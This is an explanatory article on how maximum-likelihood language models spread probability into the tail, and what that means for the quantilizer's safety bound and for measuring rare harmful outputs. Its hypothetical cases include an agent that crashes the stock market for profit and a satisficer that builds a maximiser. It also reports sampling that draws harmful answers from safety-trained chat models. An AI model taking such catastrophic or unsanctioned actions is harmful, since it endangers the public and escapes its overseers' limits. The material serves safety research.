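# The tails of maximum-likelihood imitators, truncation sampling, and the quantilizer's safety bound

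## What are an imitator's tail and a quantilizer?

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. An imitator is a language model trained only to predict what people write. Its probabilities approximate how often people would write each continuation, so text drawn at random from them reads roughly like human writing. The continuations that people rarely or never write make up the tail of the distribution, where the approximation is hardest to check. Practitioners often cut off part of the tail when they generate text, mainly because it contains a lot of nonsense. The tail also matters for the quantilizer, an agent proposed by AI safety researchers that picks at random among the better actions a person might take. Its safety depends on how rare catastrophic actions are in the distribution it draws from.

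### Predicting and sampling text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model returns a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. These probabilities sum to one. In a simplified example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

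To write text, a program picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. This is sampling. If the first draw is "all", the next distribution in the textbook's example gives "the" 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

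P(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

So "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, while "all of" has 0.44 × 0.02, a little under 0.01.

Any particular long text is improbable because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A passage of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, though nothing in it would surprise a reader. A description of a tail therefore needs to specify whether it consists of next tokens or whole sequences. Small risks at each step can also accumulate over a document. If a sampler has one chance in a thousand at each step of drawing a token that no person would write there, it has a 63 percent chance of drawing at least one over a thousand tokens.

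Truncation sampling is the usual remedy. At each step, the program sets some next-token probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Top-k, nucleus and min-p are well-known rules for choosing which probabilities to set to zero.

### What training minimises

The human distribution, D, gives the true probability that the imitated people would produce each continuation or action. The learned distribution, P, is the trained model's estimate of D. Developers have only samples from D, namely what people happened to write or do.

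Log loss scores a single prediction. If x is what actually comes next, the loss is

loss(x) = −log P(x)

The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. In the textbook's example, the loss is 1.2 bits if "all" comes next and 3.6 bits if "that" does. If the model gave probability zero to something that then occurred, the loss would be infinite.

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make the training text as probable as possible, which is the same as making its total log loss as small as possible:

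θ* = argmax over θ of Σᵢ log P_θ(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Even a perfect model has some log loss, because people are not fully predictable. The average extra loss that comes from using P where D is true is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, or forward KL:

KL(D‖P) = Σₓ D(x) log [D(x) / P(x)]

Minimising average log loss over the human distribution also minimises forward KL, because the best achievable loss does not depend on the model.

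In the forward KL, D(x) weights every term in the sum. If people in some situation always do A and never do B, a model that gives B a probability of 1 percent has a forward KL of about 0.015 bits, which is nearly perfect. With the two distributions swapped, KL(P‖D) is infinite, because the model sometimes does something that people never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) build a short proof on much the same example in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, and observe that a small forward KL is typically all one can expect of a model trained to imitate.

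### Three things called the tail

In general, the tail is the many outcomes that each have low probability. But people who worry about an imitator's tail often have quite different outcomes in mind from people who defend it.

Some of them are rare but sound human choices. Jurafsky and Martin take one of their example contexts from the opening of "Autumn Night", a prose poem by the Chinese writer Lu Xun. Two trees stand beyond the garden wall, and one is a date tree. Almost any reader would expect the other to be a different kind, but Lu Xun wrote that it was also a date tree, and the line became famous. A good imitator should give such a continuation a small but nonzero probability.

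P can also give probability to outcomes that people would never produce, which are those with zero probability under D. This probability is called off-support mass. The University of Washington's lecture *Large Language Models* gives an example of what sampling from the full learned distribution can produce: "The city of Paris is accordion Tuesday gravel." The zero is an idealisation, because we can't distinguish a probability of zero from one in a trillion using any finite collection of text. In practice, one also has to worry about outcomes that people produce very occasionally and the model produces far more often.

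Finally, there are rare catastrophic actions. *New paper*, the announcement of the quantilizer by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Human traders could also cause a crash but seldom do, so D gives a crash a small probability.

Low probability and harm are different properties. The second date tree is improbable but harmless, and the sentence about the accordion is merely useless. Common patterns can also be harmful. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a model trained repeatedly on sentences like "The professor said that he" might learn to link professors only with male pronouns. A rule based only on probabilities can't distinguish a harmful outcome, such as a market crash, from a harmless one, such as a date tree.

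### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor developed the quantilizer while a research fellow at MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page lists Taylor's first post on the subject under September 2015. A paper followed in the proceedings of AAAI's 2016 workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*.

Taylor started from a weakness of agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent takes the action that scores highest, and if its utility function leaves out something people care about, that action may well sacrifice it. A quantilizer also has a utility function, but it draws its candidate actions from a base distribution, which might, for example, weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks these actions by utility and samples from the top fraction, q.

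Suppose a trader has ten possible plans and is equally likely to follow any of them. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 ranks the plans by expected profit, discards the bottom eight, and picks one of the top two at random. Each of those two now has a probability of 0.5 instead of the trader's 0.1, which makes it 1/q = 5 times as likely.

When the plans are not equally likely, the quantilizer keeps the top fraction q of the probability rather than the top fraction q of the plans. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact rule. The quantilizer starts at the top of the ranking and divides each plan's base probability by q. The plan that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability remains, and every plan below it gets zero. In the following example, plan 1 earns the most because it crashes the market, and the trader would follow it one time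 in a thousand.

| Plan, ranked by expected profit | Base distribution | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | Times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (crashes the market) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.495 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.500 | 3.3 |
| 4 to 10, together | 0.750 | 0 | 0 |

A maximiser would follow plan 1 every time, whereas the quantilizer follows it once in two hundred times. By Carey's lemma, a q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. At q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it comes to choose the best action that has nonzero probability under the base distribution.

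This cap on probabilities is also a cap on harm. In discussions of quantilizers, cost means harm that the utility function leaves out, and in the standard bound it is never negative. If no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier, then expected cost cannot rise by more than that factor either:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

An agent that samples from the top 10 percent has at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one that samples from the top 1 percent has at most a hundred times. So if people cause a catastrophe in one decision in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 over their true distribution causes it in at most one in ten thousand.

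This is attractive because nobody has to know which action is catastrophic. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected the apples, but picking the apple that scores highest on a flawed standard might select the rotten one.

Taylor's January 2016 post *Another view of quantilizers* explains the point in a second way. It treats the utility function as an estimate of what people really want, and assumes that the estimate is accurate on average over the base distribution. An action that is very rare in that distribution can have a greatly inflated score without changing the average much. A maximiser will find such an action, but a quantilizer can put only limited probability on it.

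An older idea, the satisficer, is an agent that settles for any action that is good enough. A standard objection is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since that is a very effective way to get a good-enough result. MIRI argued that a quantilizer would seldom do this, provided that such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution.

MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and that much depends on how one specifies the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant add that it is risky to let anyone adjust q, since lowering it appears to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without much warning.

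### When the base distribution is learned

The calculation above assumed that the quantilizer draws from the human distribution. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from. The obvious candidate is an imitator, a model trained on records of what people do to predict their behavior. Its distribution P would then replace the D in the theory.

Carey tested something close to this on three small control tasks and video games, by recording people playing, ranking the recordings by an imperfect score, and training imitators on the best fraction. These learned quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents that maximised the imperfect score. Compared with plain imitation, they did substantially better in one task, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. Carey says the theory might not carry over because the learner has only samples from the base distribution,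 and because the trained network only approximates the quantilizer that the theorem describes.

The safety bound also depends on which human distribution one starts from. In *RyanCarey's Shortform*, RyanCarey (2021) suggested that one can model text generators such as GPT-3 as quantilizers with a very low q, equal to the probability that a person would produce the prompt. If one human text in a billion begins with a given prompt, supplying that prompt can make a text a billion times more likely than it is in human writing at large, so the general harmlessness of human writing guarantees very little. The bound is useful only if catastrophes are rare in what people do in the situation at hand.

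A quantilizer built on an imitator makes no action more than 1/q times likelier than the model P does, but people's record supports a safety guarantee relative to D, the distribution of their own actions. The density ratio, P(a)/D(a), is how many times likelier the model makes an action than people do. If the model gives a one in a thousand chance to the catastrophe that people cause once in a million decisions, the density ratio is 1,000. With q = 0.01, the bound on the quantilizer's chance of causing the catastrophe then rises from one in ten thousand to one in ten. Yet this error adds only about 0.001 bits to the forward KL if the model is otherwise accurate, so a good average score would not reveal it.

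How large can the density ratio become on actions that people almost never take? This question is clearest for models trained only to predict human text. Most deployed models in 2026 have also been trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs instead of matching them to human text.

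## Why does maximum-likelihood training give probability to things people rarely do?

Maximum-likelihood training penalizes a model far more for giving too little probability to things people rarely do than for giving too much.

### The price of two mistakes

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and at a given point in a text people only ever use a few hundred of them. The model might take 1 percent of the probability from those tokens and spread it evenly over the others. Each unused token then gets about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Every token that people use becomes 1 percent less likely than it should be, so the average log loss rises by −log₂ 0.99, or 0.0145 bits.

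Suppose the model doesn't hedge, and gives a probability of one in a million to a token that people use 1 percent of the time. Its average loss rises by 0.12 bits, eight times as much as hedging would add. If it gives the token zero probability, the average loss is infinite.

| Error at one step | Average extra log loss |
|---|---|
| Reserves 0.1 percent for unused tokens | 0.0014 bits |
| Reserves 1 percent for unused tokens | 0.0145 bits |
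| Gives 10⁻⁶ to a token that people use 1 percent of the time | 0.12 bits |
| Gives 10⁻⁹ to that token | 0.22 bits |
| Gives 0 to that token | infinite |

Each training step also pushes unlikely tokens down only weakly. The network gives every token a score, which training raises or lowers. The gradient formula in *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) implies that under log loss, each example raises the observed token's score in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave that token, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its own probability. The downward push on a token with probability 2 × 10⁻⁷ is therefore about five million times weaker than the upward push on an observed token to which the model had given a very low probability. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites log loss as a reward of 1/P for the observed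 token and zero for all others, so the other tokens lose probability only because the probabilities must sum to one.

Log loss favours a fat tail only as a hedge against uncertainty about D. With unlimited data, a flexible enough model and perfect optimisation, maximum likelihood would recover D, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *MixCE*. Suppose the evidence leaves a 1 percent chance that people use a token 1 percent of the time and a 99 percent chance that they never use it. The probability that minimises expected loss is the weighted average of the two cases, one in ten thousand. In 99 out of 100 such cases, people never use the token, so this probability is off-support mass. A Bayesian imitator does this averaging explicitly, which matters most in novel situations.

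### Forward and reverse KL on two peaks

A model may also spread its probability because it cannot represent the true distribution. For example, 49.5 percent of cyclists who come to a tree in the middle of a path might pass it on the left, 49.5 percent on the right, and 1 percent might ride straight into it. A model trained to imitate them has one adjustable parameter, which shifts probability between left and right. The model's probability of riding straight always equals the geometric mean of the other two probabilities.

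| | Left | Straight on | Right | Forward KL, bits | Reverse KL, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists (D) | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with the lowest forward KL | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.51 | 1.31 |
| Model with the lowest reverse KL | 0.969 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 3.97 | 0.98 |

Maximum likelihood picks the even split, since any other setting makes one of the two common routes too improbable. The fitted model hits the tree a third of the time, 33 times as often as the cyclists do. Reverse KL, KL(P‖D), weights each term by the model's own probability, so it penalises the model for giving probability to routes people don't take. Minimising it produces a model that favours the left (the mirror image scores equally well). This model hits the tree only three times as often as people do, but it almost never goes right.

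Kang and Hashimoto (2020) show the same effect in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* by fitting a single bell curve to data with two humps. The curve with the lowest log loss covers both humps, and its most likely value falls between them, where there are hardly any data.

Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off in an artificial language whose true probabilities they knew. They made a table of how often each token follows each other token, set half of the entries to zero to forbid those transitions, drew 50,000 sequences, and trained a small neural network on them. With 20 tokens, the network trained on forward KL gave each forbidden token an average probability of 0.000144. About ten tokens are forbidden at each step, so together they received roughly 0.14 percent of the next-token probability. Training on reverse KL reduced this about twentyfold, but the network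 fit the language worse overall. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true distribution, a symmetric measure of the gap between the two, was about 180 times higher.

With 500 tokens and the same number of training sequences, the average probability that the forward-KL model gave each forbidden token rose to 0.00149. There were about 250 forbidden tokens, so together they received 37 percent of the probability. The network was tiny, so these numbers are a poor guide to the tail of a large model, but they show how quickly off-support probability can grow when the data and the network are too limited for what the model has to learn.

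### A language model as a smoothed distribution

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) turned the idea of hedging into an explicit model in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*. They treat the learned distribution in each context as a mixture:

P(x) = λ D(x) + (1 − λ) Q(x)

Here Q is a smoothing distribution that is close to uniform, and λ is the share of the mixture that comes from people. Less smoothing means a larger λ. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formulas don't.)

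The model makes two assumptions. The first is that Q gives every token nearly the same probability, between (1 − δ)/|V| and (1 + δ)/|V|, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and δ is a small constant. The second is that smoothing is limited. λ never falls below a floor, λ_min, for which the authors suggest a value such as 0.8, and it rises towards one where people's choices are more varied. If people never use token x, then D(x) is zero and only the smoothing term remains. It has two upper limits:

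P(x) ≤ (1 − λ_min)(1 + δ) / |V|

P(x) ≤ α exp(−h)

In the second limit, h is the entropy of D, a measure of how varied people's choices are, and α is a constant. If people choose evenly among 1,000 tokens, exp(−h) is one in a thousand.

With 50,000 tokens, λ_min = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the first limit is 4.4 × 10⁻⁶. Each off-support token is therefore unlikely, but together they could hold almost 20 percent of the probability. Hewitt and colleagues used these limits to design a truncation rule called eta-sampling.

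The limits apply to P, but a quantilizer's safety bound requires a limit on P/D. Dividing the mixture by D(x) gives a density ratio of λ + (1 − λ) Q(x)/D(x), which grows without limit as D(x) shrinks toward zero. In a model with only 1 percent smoothing, a token that people use once in a billion times gets a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷ from the smoothing alone, so the density ratio is about 200. For a token that people use once in a trillion times, the ratio is about 200,000.

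To show what smoothing does to text, Hewitt and colleagues used a 5-gram model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training text. Without smoothing, it wrote locally coherent prose about a flight controller for a drone. After they mixed in a uniform distribution, the text broke down in the middle of a medical sentence, into "Hawkingû McK 400 ruled restrainedcombeblow uncle cowork". Once the sampler draws a word that never followed the previous four in training, the model has no counts for the new four-word phrase, so the next word is drawn from the uniform distribution alone. Hewitt and colleagues added the smoothing themselves, so the demonstration doesn't establish that a neural network contains anything similar.

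They call the mixture an idealised assumption, and say that its "probably the most tenuous" part is that the model estimates high-entropy distributions better. They argue in its defence that contexts with very varied continuations, such as a text that begins with "The", tend to have a great many examples.

Later evidence counts against this. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared the predictions of the Pythia models, an open family with up to 12 billion parameters, with the actual frequencies of next tokens in their training text. Izzo measured the gap by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 to 1. Among contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, the entropy of the real continuations had a rank correlation of +0.81 with the largest model's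 distance from them. So the model tended to fit a context worse when its continuations were more varied, even with plenty of examples. After one common markup tag, the real continuations were about as varied as an even choice among 47 tokens, while the model's were as varied as an even choice among 970.

This measures total mismatch rather than off-support mass, and the fit improved on longer inputs. Still, the model was much too spread out in the kind of case where the mixture predicts little smoothing.

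The assumption that Q is near-uniform is also doubtful. Neural networks generalise from similar words, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, so their errors should fall more often on tokens that resemble the right ones. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 XL, which ranks some implausible tokens above plausible ones after the word "Taylor". A harmful action that closely resembles an ordinary one could therefore get much more than a uniform share of the error.

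### What the output layer cannot express

The last step of a language model adds some spread of its own. The network compresses the context into a list of d numbers, the hidden state, and computes each token's score z as a weighted sum of them. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u)

Every token in the vocabulary gets some probability, however absurd it would be, because an exponential is never zero. But the total probability of the absurd tokens can be tiny. A token whose score is 25 below the highest has a probability of at most 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, and 50,000 such tokens have a combined probability of less than one in a million.

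The softmax bottleneck may be more serious. The imitator of the cyclists was an extreme case, with d = 1. Its three scores were h, 0 and −h, and no value of h makes both sides likely and the middle unlikely. Real models have thousands of numbers in the hidden state, but they have tens of thousands of tokens to score. A matrix of a model's log-probabilities for many contexts has a rank (the number of independent patterns in it) of at most d + 1. Finlayson and colleagues explain that if the true matrix has a higher rank, some error must remain, whatever the weights. Yang and colleagues had earlier hypothesized that the true rank is higher.

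Izzo tested the bottleneck explanation on about 84,000 contexts by looking for the best approximation with rank 2,560, the limit for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. This approximation came far closer to the real frequencies than even the largest trained models did, so the bottleneck can't explain most of the spread in that sample. However, a model in training has to fit some 300 billion predictions, which may be harder to compress.

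*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) adds that the rank limit does not restrict which token can be ranked most likely, and treats the bottleneck as a problem of how models learn. Sampling would reveal such errors even if always choosing the most likely token never did.

### How small errors add up

If a model has off-support mass ε at every step, the chance of drawing at least one off-support token in n steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, so a risk of 0.1 percent per token becomes 63 percent over 1,000 tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) takes a tail of 3 percent as typical, which makes an implausible token almost certain within 500 tokens. To keep the risk below 1 percent over 1,000 tokens, the off-support mass would have to be no more than about one in 100,000 per token.

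Log loss rises very little when a model gives a small probability to tokens that no person would write. If a model puts 0.1 percent of its probability on such tokens at each step, and has no other fault, its extra loss over 1,000 tokens is only 1.4 bits, although most of the documents it generates at that length contain at least one of them.

Density ratios multiply in the same way. If a model overestimates every token of a particular 1,000-token plan by 1 percent, it makes the plan about 21,000 times too likely. Over- and underestimates will partly cancel in most texts, but a safety bound also has to hold for plans in which the errors don't cancel.

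The formula also assumes that each step is as accurate as the last. The model is trained to predict the next token after text that people wrote, but in generation it continues its own text. One odd token can therefore produce a context that was rare or absent in training, and the next prediction may be worse. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, using a small network as the "human" source so that they knew the true probabilities. For a model trained by maximum likelihood, the excess error from continuing its own text was 40.1 percent. The model also overestimated the probability of corrupted sentences, and by more as they grew longer. These figures may not carry over to current models, because a large network can generalise from similar contexts and so recover better than the 5-gram model.

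### Training objectives that cover less

If log loss causes the spread, a different loss might prevent it. Kang and Hashimoto read 300 headlines from a dataset used to train summarisers and found that 35 percent contained facts missing from the article. These headlines had an average log loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the rest, so a model can reduce its loss considerably by learning to invent facts. To prevent this, they proposed loss truncation, which first trains the model on all the examples and then skips those with the highest loss.

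"Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation" evaluated its method with HUSE, which combines human ratings with model probabilities to estimate how hard it is to tell generated text from human text. Loss truncation, which ignores part of the human-written training text, scored 0.58, a modest net gain over the 0.55 for ordinary training with full sampling. The quality component rose from 0.58 to 0.70, while diversity fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

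Ji and colleagues aimed at total variation distance instead. It has an appealing interpretation, which *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) proves: the distance equals one minus twice the error rate of the best possible classifier for telling model text from human text. Since nobody can compute it without knowing D, they use an approximation called TaiLr, which multiplies the log loss of each observed token by

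P / (γ + (1 − γ)P)

With γ = 0, TaiLr is ordinary log loss. With γ = 0.1, a token at probability 0.5 keeps 91 percent of its weight, and one at 0.001 keeps 1 percent. TaiLr reduced the excess error in the synthetic test from 40.1 to 8.6 percent. In story writing, it raised Mauve, an automatic measure of similarity to human text, from 56 to 65. Loss truncation scored only 45 on the same task because it discarded long stories, so the model learned to write short ones.

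MixCE combines forward and reverse cross-entropy. The reverse half also requires D, so Zhang and colleagues replace that half with an approximation that gives more weight to tokens the model already assigns high probability. When human judges compared unfiltered samples from GPT-2 models trained with MixCE and with maximum likelihood, they preferred MixCE by 135 to 85 on Wikipedia text and by 139 to 79 on web text, but did not prefer it on stories. Most of MixCE's advantage on automatic measures disappeared once Zhang and colleagues tuned nucleus sampling for both models. In the artificial language with 20 tokens, the approximation kept little of reverse KL's strictness, reducing the average probability of a forbidden token only from 0.000144 to 0.000125.

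Even exact versions of these objectives would help a quantilizer only to a limited extent. Consider again the model that gives a one in a thousand chance to a catastrophe people cause once in a million decisions. Its total variation distance from people is about 0.001, and its reverse KL is under 0.01 bits. Reverse KL is infinite if the model gives any probability to an action people never take, but it penalizes an action they take extremely rarely only mildly.

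In 2025 and 2026, researchers studied related losses, mostly for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples. Li and colleagues compared log loss with a loss of −P, which gives little weight to tokens that are improbable under the model. On mathematics, where the base model was already strong, one 7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.5 with −P and 22.7 with log loss. The two losses performed about equally on medical questions, and log loss did better on puzzles unlike anything in pretraining, where the model had to learn from low-probability tokens.

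*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) calls the −P loss "recently popularized", and *LP-SFT* (2026) lists several other alternatives. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes such methods as training towards a mixture of the observed token and a distribution based on the model, as TaiLr does. However, these methods are usually meant to improve answers, and a loss that discounts surprising tokens also discounts the rare things people really do.

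Wu and colleagues tried the idea in pretraining, on models with up to 20 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. One version penalised every wrong token outside the model's top 100. Models trained this way predicted text about as well as ordinarily trained ones, and generally matched or slightly beat them on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But the penalty depends only on a token's rank, so it applies to rare, sensible words as well as to nonsense.

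## How accurate are the tails of trained language models?

Trained models give the tail roughly the right total probability but divide it wrongly among the sentences in it. In the most direct test, they gave too little probability to rare, well-formed sentences and too much to garbled ones. Researchers can estimate some probabilities that are too small to measure by sampling, but they have checked those estimates only on small models or on fairly common events.

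### A test with known probabilities

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, put a language model in the place of people, as Ji and colleagues did, so that they knew the true probabilities. They trained a GPT2-medium network on 1.5 million sentences of web text and let this source play the part of D. They then trained new networks on a million of its sentences, and scored 500,000 fresh ones under both distributions. Their error measure is the logarithm of the density ratio:

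error(x) = log P(x) − log D(x)

The new networks underestimated the probability of most of the fresh sentences, and by more for rarer ones. Any imperfect model will on average underestimate the text it imitates, because the error averaged over sentences drawn from D equals −KL(D‖P), which is negative whenever P differs from D. The informative results are how the error grows with rarity and where the missing probability went.

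The networks did not overestimate the probability of common sentences, so LeBrun and colleagues looked elsewhere for the missing probability. They damaged the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or substituting tokens at random, up to 30 times each, which produced 15 million sequences. Among sequences that were equally rare under D, the network underestimated those taken directly from the source and overestimated the heavily damaged ones. It also overestimated strings of random tokens. LeBrun and colleagues conclude that these models tend to "spread probability mass too uniformly across the space of possible sequences", as one would expect if training rewards hedging.

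Increasing the training data from one million to 30 million sentences lowered GPT2-medium's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among) from 25.4 to 21.6. The error on rare sentences also fell at first, but levelled off well above zero. Networks that started from the public pretrained GPT-2 weights showed the same pattern.

The networks did much better on sentences they had already seen. After about five passes through the million training sentences, GPT2-medium gave them almost exactly the right probabilities, however rare they were. It still underestimated equally rare sentences that were not in the training set. An imitator of human behavior might likewise be accurate about a rare action that is in its training data and wrong about an equally rare one that isn't.

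Long sentences are rarer than short ones and contain more token errors to add up, but accumulation at a constant rate can't fully explain the pattern. LeBrun and colleagues predicted the error on long sentences by multiplying the average error per token by sentence length, and the actual error was larger.

LeBrun and colleagues also varied how predictable a whole artificial language was, and found smaller errors when its choices were more varied. This supports the assumption by Hewitt and colleagues that models estimate varied distributions better, but Izzo's measurements on the Pythia models support the opposite. Izzo compared contexts within real text, so that result bears more directly on human writing.

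The artificial language is also a rough stand-in for English. One of its sentences describes a woman in a car with "her husband, elizabeth bailey". LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that real language probably has more structure, but they expected their task to be easier than the real one because most of the new networks had the same architecture as the source. The largest new network was GPT2-large, with under a billion parameters. The experiment therefore shows the direction of the error in small models, but not how much of it persists in the far larger models of 2026.

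A similar result appears in models that generate graphs instead of text. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) compared how often patterns occurred in training graphs and in generated ones. On one dataset, the rank correlation between the two frequencies was 0.91 for common patterns and 0.42 for rare ones. The models never generated some of the rare patterns.

### Human text and the size of the tail

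With real human text, one can count how often people choose tokens from a model's tail, though one can't compare probabilities sentence by sentence. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models over 5,261 samples of fiction, encyclopedia articles and news, and recorded how each model ranked every token the writer chose. The median rank was 1 or 2, but the mean was between 50 and 155 because writers occasionally chose a token that the model ranked very low.

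They then compared, at various cutoffs, the probability that the model put beyond the cutoff with the share of human tokens that fell there. Tokens outside the model's top 10 held about 18 percent of its probability and made up 18.8 percent of what people wrote. For tokens outside the top 50, the figures were about 8 percent and 8.1 percent. In all twelve settings they compared, the human share matched or slightly exceeded the model's, so if anything, these models put too little probability in the tail as a whole.

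Training should produce a match like this. Suppose that people choose tokens beyond some cutoff 8 percent of the time, and the model gives those tokens only 4 percent of the probability. Doubling their probabilities and scaling down the rest would reduce log loss by 0.024 bits per token, which is more than the loss added by putting 1 percent of the probability on tokens people never use.

But a model can give the tail the correct total probability and still be very wrong about individual tokens. Suppose 40,000 tokens lie beyond the cutoff and share 4 percent of the model's probability equally, so each has a probability of one in a million. People also choose tokens beyond the cutoff 4 percent of the time, but they use only 400 of them, each with a probability of one in ten thousand. The totals match, yet the model makes each of those 400 tokens 100 times too rare, and 99 percent of its tail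 is off-support mass, on tokens people never use.

Errors can also cancel between contexts. A model might put too much probability in the tail where the next word is nearly certain and too little where many words are plausible, and still have the right average. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that the match does not by itself show that a model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities agree with actual frequencies. They add that token-level rates do not determine what happens over a whole passage, since exclusions at different positions can depend on each other.

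Human text is also poorly suited to finding a model's overestimates. The outcomes that a model makes at least 1,000 times likelier than people do have a combined probability of at most one under P, and therefore at most one in a thousand under D. On average, they make up at most 0.1 percent of a human test set, even if the model produces them most of the time.

### Facts seen once

Some errors in the tail come from information that the training data don't contain. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the probability that the next observation will be something new:

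missing mass ≈ N₁ / N

Here N is the number of observations, and N₁ is the number of items that have occurred exactly once. This works because an observation removed at random from the sample is new relative to the rest exactly when its item occurred only once, which has probability N₁/N. If a record of a million actions contains 50,000 that occur once, about 5 percent of future actions will be ones that are not in the record.

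LeBrun and colleagues applied the estimate to phrases from web text. For phrases of three or more tokens, the chance of seeing a new one was still substantial after ten million observations.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala use this estimate to argue that calibrated models will make false statements about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose that 10 percent of the birthday statements in the training text give a fact that appears there only once. By Good–Turing, about 10 percent of the birthday statements people later write will give facts that are missing from the training text. A calibrated model has to assign roughly that much probability to unseen birthdays. The training text doesn't show which of the 365 or so possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of that probability goes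 to false statements.

The argument matters here because the error comes from limits on what can be inferred from the training data, rather than from how well the model was trained. A model can assign the right total probability to unseen things and still put most of it on the wrong ones. Rare human actions are not always arbitrary in this way, since a model may be able to predict them from other behavior. When it can't, it has to spread probability over the possible actions.

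Collecting more data reduces the missing mass slowly. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examines a simplified case in which item frequencies follow a power law, and explains that a larger sample keeps turning up new rare items. If the i-th most common item has probability proportional to i^−α, the missing mass after m observations shrinks roughly as m^−(1 − 1/α). A thousand times more data reduces it tenfold when α = 1.5, but only about halves it when α = 1.1.

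### What clean samples can rule out

The simplest way to measure a rare behavior is to sample from the model many times and count. If an event has probability p, then n independent samples will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If an event never occurs in 10,000 samples, the 95 percent upper limit on its probability is three in ten thousand, though the actual probability may be far lower. Showing at the same confidence level that an event is rarer than one in a million takes three million samples without an occurrence, and a person or program has to check every one.

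Small samples can miss harmful answers in a model's tail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five open chat models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely token at each step, it gave a harmful response to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74 percent of them. These models are not pure imitators, because further training has pushed harmful answers into the tail, but small samples can also miss rare answers from an imitator.

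### Estimating events too rare to sample

Importance sampling is a standard way to get past this limit. Instead of drawing from P, one draws from another distribution, R, that makes the event much more common, and then corrects for the difference:

P(event) = average over x drawn from R of [P(x) / R(x)] × 1(x is the event)

The last factor is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has a probability of one in a million under P and one in ten under R, each occurrence has a weight of about one in a hundred thousand, and a few hundred samples are enough. The average is correct as long as R covers every way the event can happen. But if R makes some of those ways very unlikely, most runs will miss them and the estimate will usually be too low.

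For R, Angell and colleagues used altered copies of each model that were more prone to harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance, they could estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand from 500 samples.

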